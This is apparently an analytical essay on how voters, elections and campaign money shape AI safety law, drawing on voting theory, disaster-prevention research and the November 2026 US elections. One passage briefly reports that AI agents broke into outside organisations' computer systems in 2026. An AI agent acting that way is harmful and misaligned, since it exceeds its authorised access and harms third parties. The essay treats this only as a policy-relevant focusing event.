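Preferences can have two peaks even on a single scale. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system, a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use, and a regulator that sets minimum levels of safety. In one example, a weak requirement on the specialist alone makes the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation. Someone who believed this might prefer a strict rule to no rule, and no rule to a weak one. Such voters would violate Black's condition, and enough of them could leave no Condorcet winner. The drop in safety arises in the model when the law regulates only the specialist, so it is less of a worry for laws that apply directly to frontier developers.

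AI laws also differ in more than strictness, which itself has several parts. They differ, for instance, in who writes them and whether they are national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that China's approach matches what citizens want on public authority but departs from it on international cooperation and, to some extent, on safety.

A majority may have no stable favourite when policies differ on several dimensions. For example, three legislators might be choosing between strict audits for the largest developers, light reporting for all developers, and no law.

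- Al wants no law, and would accept reporting more readily than audits.
- Bob wants strict audits, and would rather have no law than paperwork for small companies.
- Cathy wants reporting from everyone, and would rather have strict audits than no law.

Al and Bob would rather have no law than reporting, Al and Cathy prefer reporting to audits, and Bob and Cathy prefer audits to no law. Each option therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others. Congleton uses the same pattern of preferences to show that a median voter does not always exist.

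In this situation, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the chair first puts audits against reporting, reporting wins and then loses to no law. Starting with reporting against no law leads to audits, because no law wins the first vote and then loses to audits. A chair who wants reporting can get it by putting audits against no law first. These results assume that all three legislators always vote for the option they prefer. They could resist by voting strategically if they knew the order of the votes and one another's preferences.

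Even when majority preferences don't form a cycle, someone who controls the agenda can get their way by keeping the popular option off it. Given the preferences in the AI Policy Institute's survey, standards would win any series of votes that included them, so an opponent of regulation would have to prevent a vote on them. A committee chair can sometimes do this, and a governor's veto gives similar power over the final choice.

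It is less clear how often cycles happen in practice. According to Congleton, a median voter exists in two dimensions only if voters' tastes are spread very symmetrically, which is rare. Grofman notes that most models from the 1970s and 1980s predicted instability in several dimensions, but that parties' records in most countries do not look like random movement. Requiring a larger majority can also make outcomes more stable. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) prove that, under certain conditions on voters' preferences, no alternative can win 64 per cent of the vote against the average voter's favourite policy. But with such a requirement, a law supported by 60 per cent could fail.

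Legislatures can also vote on one part of a law at a time. If each legislator's view on audits doesn't depend on which companies the law covers, and their view on coverage doesn't depend on the audits, each vote has its own median and there is no cycle among the votes. In AI laws, these views will often depend on each other. Bob would support strict audits for five large companies but might oppose them for five hundred small ones.

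Finally, a vote does not count harm to people who cannot vote, including children, future generations and people in other countries. Suppose the first electorate in the worked example has three foreign neighbours, who would each lose 500 in an accident and would pay nothing for the rule. Counting them raises the best level of strictness from 2.20 to 2.64, while the majority still chooses 1.61. Counting people abroad can also lower the best level, because they too lose if regulation delays a useful product. A vote in one American state leaves out most of a developer's customers and most of the people its models could harm.

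### Formal models of voting on AI

There does not seem to be a published model in which voters choose the strictness of an AI safety law. The nearest, Roy and Saha's *Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (2025), is about jobs. In its model, which is in the tradition of Downs, parties compete by promising to limit automation and share out the money it generates. AI displaces less-skilled workers more than others.

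The winning policy depends on how productive the automation is. If it is very productive, the policy allows as much of it as possible and distributes the whole surplus among the working population. Every worker may lose their job, but most can expect to receive more than their old wage. If automation produces only a small surplus, the winning policy restricts it enough to protect high-skilled workers, including the worker with median skills. The remaining workers may still lose their jobs and get no compensation. Roy and Saha find that democracy achieves the best outcome for workers when automation is very productive, but may otherwise allow too much or too little of it.

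In the second result, as with the first electorate in the worked example, the majority protects itself and leaves a minority exposed. But unemployment is easier to vote on than an AI accident. Workers have some idea how secure their jobs are, and a government can compensate people who lose them. Voters disagree about whether an AI accident will ever happen, and no payment could make up for a large loss of life. Many of the victims might also live outside the country that held the vote.

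Models of AI safety usually give a regulator the role that Roy and Saha give to voters. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), a developer is more optimistic than the public about the harm its system could do to people other than its users. People can refuse to buy the system, but without regulation their fears about harm to others don't affect whether the developer releases it. Under the best policy in the model, the regulator either approves the system or requires a limited trial and uses the results to decide whether to allow full release.

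Guerreiro and colleagues do not work out how the households in their model would vote, but the result follows from their assumptions. All households are identical, so they would all vote the same way. The developer is a monopolist and charges users the highest price they will pay, which leaves them no net benefit, while everyone suffers the harm to third parties. Households that cared only about their own welfare would therefore ban any system with some expected harm of this kind, even one whose value far exceeded the harm, which is an extreme case of over-regulation. A share of the profits could change their votes, much as sharing the surplus makes automation acceptable in Roy and Saha's model. Actual users keep much of the benefit, since many AI products are cheap or free, so real voters have more reason to allow them.

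Researchers have also applied social choice theory, the field that includes Black's theorem, to the development of AI systems. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want the people affected by an AI system to have a say in its development, for instance over its training data, its objectives and whether anyone should build it at all. They propose voting methods for these decisions and ways to judge whether the methods are fair. They see this as a complement to regulation and do not model votes on laws. Their approach could affect the demand for strict rules, since people who had some control over a system's design might feel less need for outside inspectors.

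## Why voters who want prevention may not get it

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, standards for AI developers were more popular than either a ban or no regulation. Voters rarely choose policies directly, though. They elect politicians and decide at the next election whether to keep them, which works best when voters can see what a politician has achieved. Audits of AI developers take time and money from the first year, but if they succeed, voters don't see the disaster they prevented.

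Suppose audits would cut the yearly risk of a serious AI disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A politician who introduced them would have a 96 per cent chance of finishing a four-year term without a disaster, compared with 92 per cent for one who did nothing. Voters would usually see no disaster under either politician, but the first would have imposed costs on someone.

### A model in which rational voters punish prevention

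Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, ask why democracies struggle to pay now for protection against natural disasters and climate change. In their model, voters are fully rational and know that the politician in office spends less on prevention than would be good for them. They still re-elect such politicians at very high rates, and they would punish one who spent more. Many other explanations assume instead that voters are short-sighted or badly informed.

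The reason is that voters can see a large prevention programme, but they can't see whether the politician wants to protect the public or has another reason for spending the money, such as contracts for friends. The following simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how this can lead to too little prevention.

| | Public-spirited politician | Self-serving politician |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all politicians | 80% | 20% |
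| Voters' gain from a large programme | 10 | 2 |
| Politician's own gain from running it | 1 | 4 |

Politicians can serve two terms. Nine in ten of each type value a second term at 6, and the rest value it at 3. Everyone expects voters to remove a politician who runs a large programme in the first term. Politicians in their second term don't face another election, so both types run a large programme then.

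1. A public-spirited politician would gain 1 from a large programme in the first term and lose a second term worth at least 3, so the programme stays small.
2. A self-serving politician would gain 4. That is too little for those who value a second term at 6, but enough for those who value it at 3.
3. Every politician who runs a large programme in the first term is therefore self-serving. Voters work this out and vote for the challenger.
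4. Among the politicians who kept the programme small, almost 82 per cent are public-spirited, compared with 80 per cent of challengers. Voters re-elect them.

In this example, 98 per cent of politicians keep their jobs. Voters know they would have gained from a large programme under either type of politician, but they vote out those who spend heavily because they infer that such politicians are self-serving and would govern that way for another term. A public-spirited politician can't show good faith by spending more, because voters would mistake that politician for a self-serving one.

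An experiment supports the idea that this kind of suspicion reduces prevention. In *Who Do You Trust?* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2023), people played a game in which citizens could contribute money to prevent a disaster. A leader knew how much prevention cost and could exaggerate the amount. In some versions of the game, leaders profited when citizens paid too much. Citizens in those versions trusted leaders less and contributed less, according to a university news report, UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* A rule that stops leaders from profiting might raise support for prevention.

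AI audits fit part of the model because their costs come before their benefits and voters can't observe why a legislator wants them. A supporter of strict audits might care about safety, but might also want to help auditing firms, protect large developers from smaller rivals or give the government more power over companies.

Other parts of the simplified example fit AI rules less well. Developers would probably pay for most audits themselves, which leaves little public money for a self-serving politician to misuse. An audit's strictness is also much harder to see than a budget, and voters can hardly punish a politician for strictness they don't notice. In the example a single incumbent makes the decision, while responsibility for AI rules is split among a legislature, a governor or president, and an agency.

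Suspicion could instead push politicians toward stricter rules, since many Americans already distrust the rules that AI companies propose. If voters take support for a lenient rule as a sign that a politician is too close to the industry, an honest politician might try to look independent by supporting stricter rules than he or she thinks best.

### What voters rewarded in American elections

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all 3,141 US counties. For each county, they added up spending in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and earthquake planning.

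They then estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote share of the president's party. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so lasting differences between counties, such as a Republican lean or frequent floods, don't bias the estimates. Unmeasured changes within a county between elections still could.

When federal disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, and each extra vote cost about $27,000. Only payments to individuals had this effect. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

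Preparedness spending was nevertheless good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that increasing it by 1 per cent over two election cycles, at a cost of $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million, which is $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because the protection lasts longer than one cycle, they put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar after allowing for interest and depreciation.

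These estimates are rough. The standard error implies a 95 per cent range of about $1.60 to $13 for the saving in the first cycle. They are also averages, and the next project would save less than the average if the government had already paid for the most urgent ones.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Voters might have credited the wrong president for slow projects, but they also didn't reward projects that began and ended within one term. They didn't reward especially large projects either. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so short memories don't seem to explain the result. Malhotra later used the findings in Good Authority, a political science website, to explain why the United States was so badly equipped for a pandemic.

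The data included no measure of news coverage, so they can't show whether voters knew about preparedness spending and ignored it or never heard of it.

### What voters say about prevention

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that this difference matters. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after attention to Covid-19 had declined. In 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. The 2023 respondents also strongly favoured prevention, though support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale.

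The wording of the questions doesn't seem to explain the answers. When asked about disaster spending, before the survey had mentioned prevention or relief, 30 per cent of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33 per cent brought up relief. Support for prevention also stayed well above support for relief after people had read arguments for both.

Respondents then rated an imaginary governor running for re-election. The governor had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention, or left prevention spending unchanged to avoid those tax rises and cuts. Respondents also saw the same two choices for relief spending. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with prevention and by 1.5 with relief.

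These results also count against Gailmard and Patty's explanation. Respondents did not find the risk of misspent money a particularly good reason to prefer relief, and most of those with little trust in government still prioritized prevention. But people may be quicker to suspect a real politician than a hypothetical one, especially after an opponent's campaign has encouraged them to.

Gilens and colleagues also looked for evidence outside surveys and found eleven state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all such referendums in a similar period, a difference of less than one referendum out of eleven. The result is still hard to reconcile with widespread indifference to prevention, although some of the votes took place soon after a disaster.

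### How both findings can be right

Both findings can be right if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. Suppose prevention spending raises support for a politician by 9.9 points among people who know about it, but only one voter in a hundred does. The gain across the electorate is then about 0.1 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero in Healy and Malhotra's data. Voters are more likely to know about relief, because it gets more news coverage and some of them receive it as a payment.

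Gilens and colleagues suggest other reasons why governments underspend on prevention that the public supports. Politicians may not know how popular it is. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Disaster victims also make louder demands than the much larger group who would benefit from prevention, and agencies may fail to deliver what politicians promise.

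Some evidence suggests that publicity helps prevention win votes. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave communities grants for disaster preparation and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points better for the party in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

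AI audits start at a disadvantage because they are less visible to voters than flood walls. A law requiring developers to publish audit findings would give its supporters something to show voters, especially if an audit had led a company to fix a dangerous flaw. But Gilens and colleagues asked about familiar dangers, and people may care less about preventing a kind of disaster they have never seen. The November 2026 elections are a more direct test of whether voters reward AI safety policies than questions about an imaginary governor.

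### Ignorance and misjudged costs

Voters have little personal reason to learn about audits. Economists call this rational ignorance, an idea from Downs's 1957 work on democracy. If a vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better AI policy would be worth $10,000 to the voter, the expected benefit of choosing correctly is a tenth of a cent, which is less than a minute of the voter's time is worth. The expected benefit is much larger for voters who count the benefit to everyone else. Gilens and colleagues think that concern for others explains much of the support for prevention, but even generous voters may leave the details to someone else.

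Ignorance is most harmful when people make the same mistake. Pauly, Kunreuther and Vaupel (1984), in *Public protection against misperceived risks*, show that when all voters underestimate a danger, they can reject protection that is worth its cost. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000. A safety measure that costs $5 per person would reduce the loss to $200, saving each person $8 on average. Voters who think the chance is only 0.5 per cent expect to save $4, so they reject the measure.

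The same voters would support a promise to compensate victims with taxes raised after an accident. They underestimate the compensation they will receive and the tax they will pay by the same amount. Elected governments may therefore pay for damage they could have prevented more cheaply. In the model, accidents strike people independently, which makes the total bill predictable. Compensation would work much less well after an AI disaster that harmed most of the population at once.

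Pauly and colleagues suggest charging people for protection only if they have an accident. In the example, charging each victim $500 would cover the $5 cost per person. Voters who thought an accident unlikely would accept this because they wouldn't expect to pay. For the same reason, people who doubt that AI is dangerous might be more willing to make developers pay for any harm than to require audits beforehand.

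People can also misjudge the cost of prevention. *Preferences for Prevention* (Andrews and Ryan, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants could earn money by making good decisions about preventing disasters. Participants assumed that expensive disasters were expensive to prevent, even when told otherwise, a mistake Andrews and Ryan call cost conflation. Participants failed to prevent small disasters and paid too much to prevent large ones that had cheap solutions. Andrews and Ryan also found that too much emphasis on the damage can undermine prevention, because people come to think the problem is too big to solve.

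This could be a problem for supporters of AI audits, which cost very little compared with a frontier model. If campaigners talk mainly about human extinction, some voters may decide that such a cheap measure can't be worth having.

### What a visible disaster changes

A disaster gives voters some of the information they would otherwise lack. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes become possible when people recognise a problem, a worked-out proposal is available and political conditions are favourable. He called this a policy window. Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of "focusing events". These are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or point to greater harm in future, and the public and officials learn of them at about the same time. Groups that already wanted a new policy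 can use such an event to argue for it.

Most disasters don't seem to have this effect. In Healy and Malhotra's data, damage in a county did not detectably increase federal spending on preparedness there.

Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, was an exception. Experts had already warned in January 2005 about weak flood defences in California's Central Valley. In 2006, 64 per cent of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Katrina probably helped, since supporters mentioned it in their ballot argument. The measure won 67 per cent of the vote in Los Angeles County, which would gain little from most of the work.

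The effect of a disaster can fade quickly. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to the flood defences as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as the top concern. The drop looks larger than it was, because the first poll allowed two answers and the second counted only one. But something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began a project to protect New Orleans and planned to complete it in 1978, but it was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

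### Audit law after Enron and WorldCom

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 is the best-known precedent for an audit law passed after a scandal. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it.

| Date in 2002 | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | The House of Representatives passes a fairly mild bill | 334–90 |
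| 18 June | The Senate Banking Committee approves a stricter bill by its chairman, Paul Sarbanes | 17–4 |
| 25 June | WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen also audited, admits to $3.8 billion of false accounting | |
| 15 July | The Senate passes the stricter bill | 97–0 |
| 25 July | Both chambers pass the final act | House 423–3, Senate 99–0 |

The act set up a board to inspect auditors and stopped them from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. Both measures made auditing stricter by making auditors more independent.

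Sarbanes's committee approved his strict bill a week before WorldCom's announcement, so the scandal can't explain why he wrote it. But it probably does explain much of the change in the votes. Opposition in the House fell from 90 members to 3 in three months, even though the final act was stricter than the first bill. Share prices were also falling, more companies were under suspicion, and members of Congress faced elections in November, so the votes can't show how much of the change was due to WorldCom alone.

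A similar law on AI would have to solve a harder technical problem. Auditors had checked company accounts for generations before Enron collapsed, whereas Brundage and colleagues thought only the lightest AI audits were feasible at the start of 2026. A legislature acting in a hurry after an AI disaster might require audits that nobody could yet carry out, or call something much weaker an audit. Either outcome is less likely if someone has already drafted a workable bill, as Sarbanes had.

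### AI incidents as focusing events

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. Respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change and unemployment. Online searches for "AI regulation" had stayed close to zero despite prominent warnings about human extinction, but rose in late August, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots.

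The timing suggests that the reports caused the rise, but searches don't show what people wanted the government to do. Someone worried about a child's use of a chatbot may want age limits and have no view on audits of frontier models. Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the conclusion, since they want to mobilise the public on AI risks. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction the least.

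In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. These break-ins are much closer to what frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. They also fit Birkland's idea of an event that points to greater harm in future, although a break-in has fewer visible victims than a flood.

Almost nine in ten of Verasight's respondents already supported independent review, so approval of audits had little room to rise. A focusing event could have more effect on how strongly people support audits, or on how much AI matters to them when they vote. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two survey waves are a useful baseline. The share who thought the government had done too little on AI rose by 3 points between them, which could be chance. Another rise of that size in a later survey would therefore be hard to attribute to the break-ins.

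Dates also help show whether a political action was a response to an incident. An inquiry that began before a break-in became public can't be a response to it, even if the inquiry was announced later. A legislator may reintroduce a bill that was written months earlier and add the incident to its title. A stricter text, or support from legislators who had opposed the same text before, would be stronger evidence that the incident had an effect. Company statements are harder to interpret. A developer that calls for national rules after its own agents have broken into another company may have changed its mind about the danger, but it may also hope to avoid stricter rules. Its earlier positions can help show which is more likely.

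If attention fades with AI as it did in New Orleans, inspections could become rarer without any vote to weaken the law. An audit requirement stays in force until the legislature repeals it, but the agency that enforces it needs new funding every year.

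## What the 2026 elections showed

On 3 November 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) thought voters seemed to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. Many voters said AI mattered to them, but the results show very little about what they want done about audits, monitoring or compute reporting.

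### Bundled issues

Voters have to accept or reject all of a candidate's positions together. Salience is how much an issue affects their choice. A voter can strongly favour audits and still ignore the issue when choosing a candidate.

Suppose 100 voters choose between Ann, who supports audits of AI developers, and Ben, who opposes them. Eighty want audits, but 55 trust Ben more on the cost of living. If everyone votes on the cost of living, Ben wins by 55 to 45, even though at least 35 of his voters want audits. If six of those 35 cared more about audits than about the cost of living, and nobody else changed sides, Ann would win by 51 to 49. The result depends on how much those few voters care about audits, and nobody could tell from the vote totals why either candidate won.

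Polls before the election suggested that AI was a low priority for voters. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI. In a separate poll, 72 per cent of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community. A few days before the vote, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) also concluded that the public was wary of AI but did not rank it high among the issues that decided votes.

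### The exit poll

The exit poll seemed to show something different. It asked people to rate various issues as a crucial factor, a major factor, a minor factor or no factor in their vote. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reproduces the results for five issues, from a sample of 79,668.

| Issue | Crucial or major factor |
|---|---|
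| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| Iran war | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centers | 56% |

AI ranked last of the five issues. On average, respondents called 3.8 of the five crucial or major. They rated each issue separately, so someone who voted solely on petrol prices could still have called AI a major factor.

In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin break the 56 per cent into 23 per cent who answered "crucial" and 33 per cent who answered "major", and present both as answers about data centres. *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News, instead reports that about a quarter of voters called AI crucial. Both articles are probably describing the same survey question, since NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in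 the midterms* (2026) explains that one polling firm, SSRS, questioned voters for several news outlets. The full sample's margin of error was only 0.6 points, so the difficulty is in knowing what the question asked about.

The pollsters asked about AI and data centres together, so we can't tell which of them voters had in mind. The 56 per cent could be made up of 50 per cent who cared about data centres and another 6 per cent who cared only about AI, or the reverse. Someone whose electricity bill had risen, someone who feared that AI would escape human control, and an electrician who hoped for work building data centres could all have given the same answer.

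The two subjects do overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters expect AI to do more harm than good and that these voters oppose a data centre in their community, while those who expect AI to help are more open to one. But The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that when researchers asked 1,000 adults in August 2026 to explain their views on data centres in their own words, most of the reasons were local. The environment was mentioned by 28 per cent of respondents, quality of life by 15 per cent and utility bills by 10 per cent. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

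It is also unclear how many votes the issue changed. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House to the Republican by 48 per cent to 25, and a link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Opposition to data centres may have drawn people to the Democrats, or people who already leaned Democratic may have adopted their candidates' view. Most Republicans in the CBS News exit poll also opposed a new data centre in their area, but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

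There were many other reasons for a Democratic victory. In another exit-poll analysis, CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on President Trump, and most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and his attack on Iran was a mistake. The president's party also typically loses midterm elections (The Straits Times, *US midterms*).

### Ballot measures on data centres

In a ballot measure, people vote on a single proposal rather than a bundle of issues. By The Conversation's count, voters approved 40 of 41 measures limiting data centres, in places from California to North Dakota. These included a 180-day moratorium in Maine, a construction ban in Ohio and a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg article, counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions.

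These votes restrict what a company may build in a particular place. They don't require it to test a model, accept monitoring or audits, or tell a government how much computing power it has used. A developer that cannot build in one town can train the same model in another.

The results are imperfect evidence even about data centres, because the measures probably reached the ballot in places where opposition was already well organised. Voters could also only accept or reject a ban, while the AI Policy Institute's survey found regulated data centres more popular than a ban. Many people who voted for a ban may therefore have preferred regulation. A ballot measure on audits would be better evidence of public demand for audits, although its wording and campaign spending could still affect the result.

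### Two networks of campaign money

Two rival networks with ties to AI companies spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal races. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light national regulation instead of separate state laws. It describes its goal as a consistent national framework that creates jobs and protects users (Leading the Future, 2025). Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

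| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic; others, some of them anonymous |
| Affiliates | Think Big (for Democrats), American Mission (for Republicans) | Jobs and Democracy PAC and others |
| Money raised before the final weeks | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
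| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit, and the fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both stressed that they were independent of the committees. Neither network came close to the $166 million spent by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, or the more than $445 million from Elon Musk.

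Many of the advertisements did not discuss AI policy. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican supported by Public First, quoted Trump's praise of her, and one for the Oregon Democrat Val Hoyle said she stood up to drug companies. Leading the Future's first advertisement, for the Texas Republican Chris Gober, called him a "Trump conservative" and praised "American technology investment" without mentioning AI. Voters persuaded by these advertisements were not expressing a view on AI rules.

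Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for Public First's, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Suppose a network supports 40 candidates who each have a 97 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 25 per cent chance. On average, about 41 of the 48 will win, or 85 per cent, even if the network's money doesn't change any votes.

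Leading the Future did much worse in close races. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites WIRED's finding that most of the group's candidates in those races lost. The most expensive defeat was that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the money came from American Mission and a closely linked committee, Building the Future. Public First's Democratic candidates did better than its Republicans, several of whom lost. The general swing against Republicans could explain both networks' losses even if AI had no effect on how people voted.

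The networks also had little involvement in most of the close contests in November. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept, a news site, which found that by late October the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A committee can influence a primary for less money because fewer people vote and many don't know the candidates. Primaries can affect who sits in Congress, but their results are a poor guide to what the whole electorate thinks.

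Candidates who win with a donor's support may not share the donor's views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor. He then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails to make AI development careful and transparent.

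### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. He ran for Congress in the 12th district, in Manhattan, and made AI safety central to his campaign. His proposals included compulsory reporting and independent safety tests for frontier models, so his race came closer than most to a vote on the duties that frontier AI laws impose. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, with about 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39.

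Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Its first advertisement said his AI bill would "crush innovation" and cost jobs, as Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports. Other advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company, which is an odd complaint from a group whose known supporters include a Palantir co-founder. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts spending by committees on Bores's side at more than $19 million:

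- more than $13 million came from Jobs and Democracy PAC (NDTV Profit gives Public First's total as $15 million);
- $3.3 million came from You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen funded;
- $2.5 million came from DREAM NYC, whose backers included AI workers.

Bores lost a race in which the two sides had roughly the same amount of outside money, about $19 million for Bores and $18 million for Lasher or against Bores. The $18 million includes at least $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, gave to support Lasher. Without it, Bores's side had more than twice as much. Lasher also had the support of the governor and of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after 34 years in Congress.

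Bettors on Kalshi, a prediction market, put Bores's chance of winning at 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and at 31 per cent the day before the primary. The attacks brought him national publicity and may have helped him. But Lasher's chance also rose, from 61 to 68 per cent, so both men mostly gained from the decline of other candidates.

The result doesn't show that Democrats in the district wanted weaker AI rules, because Lasher, the winner, also supported regulation. He backed a national moratorium on data centres and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the race. The result also doesn't show whether he would have beaten Bores in a two-man race, since he won without a majority and more than a fifth of voters chose other candidates.

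The defeat also caused trouble for the winning side. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

### Doug Fiefia in Utah

On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, defeated the sitting state senator Dan McCay in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Earlier in the year Fiefia had sponsored HB 286, a frontier AI bill that died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have covered developers of models above 10^26 operations and required the largest of them to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days.

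Fiefia defied his own party's White House on frontier AI and still won the Republican primary easily, but the result alone can't establish whether sponsoring HB 286 won him votes. He had also sponsored a law that lets people move their data between social media services, and voters may have had reasons to reject McCay that had nothing to do with technology. Separating these explanations would require knowing what the campaign was about and how many voters had heard of HB 286.

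### What so few contests can show

Two other state legislators who wrote AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the US House with Public First's support. Rutinel made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign. Of these four legislators, three won and Bores lost. If each had an even chance of winning regardless of their AI laws, at least three of the four would win 31 per cent of the time. Their chances were not even, and Wiener and Rutinel both ran as Democrats in an excellent year for the party.

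A better test would compare each candidate's vote share with what their party could normally expect in that district. Suppose local events and personal qualities typically move that share by 5 points in either direction. With four candidates, the average would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so even a real gain of 3 points from supporting audits would be hard to distinguish from chance. To detect a gain of 1 point with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need about 100 candidates. Those candidates would also have to resemble other candidates in everything except their position on audits, which is unlikely.

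The four races are more useful as evidence against strong claims. Wiener and Rutinel won, so writing an AI law does not necessarily end a political career, and Fiefia's victory suggests the same is true for some Republicans. Bores's defeat makes it hard to argue that a well-funded safety platform is enough to win, even among Democrats. Money from opponents of regulation doesn't guarantee success either, as Graham found.

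Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters' views on AI more than the industry's spending. If he is right, the election could lead to stricter rules even though few people voted for a candidate because of audits. But AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out. With 56 seats, the Democrats would need at least four Republicans.

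## How organised interests push strictness up or down

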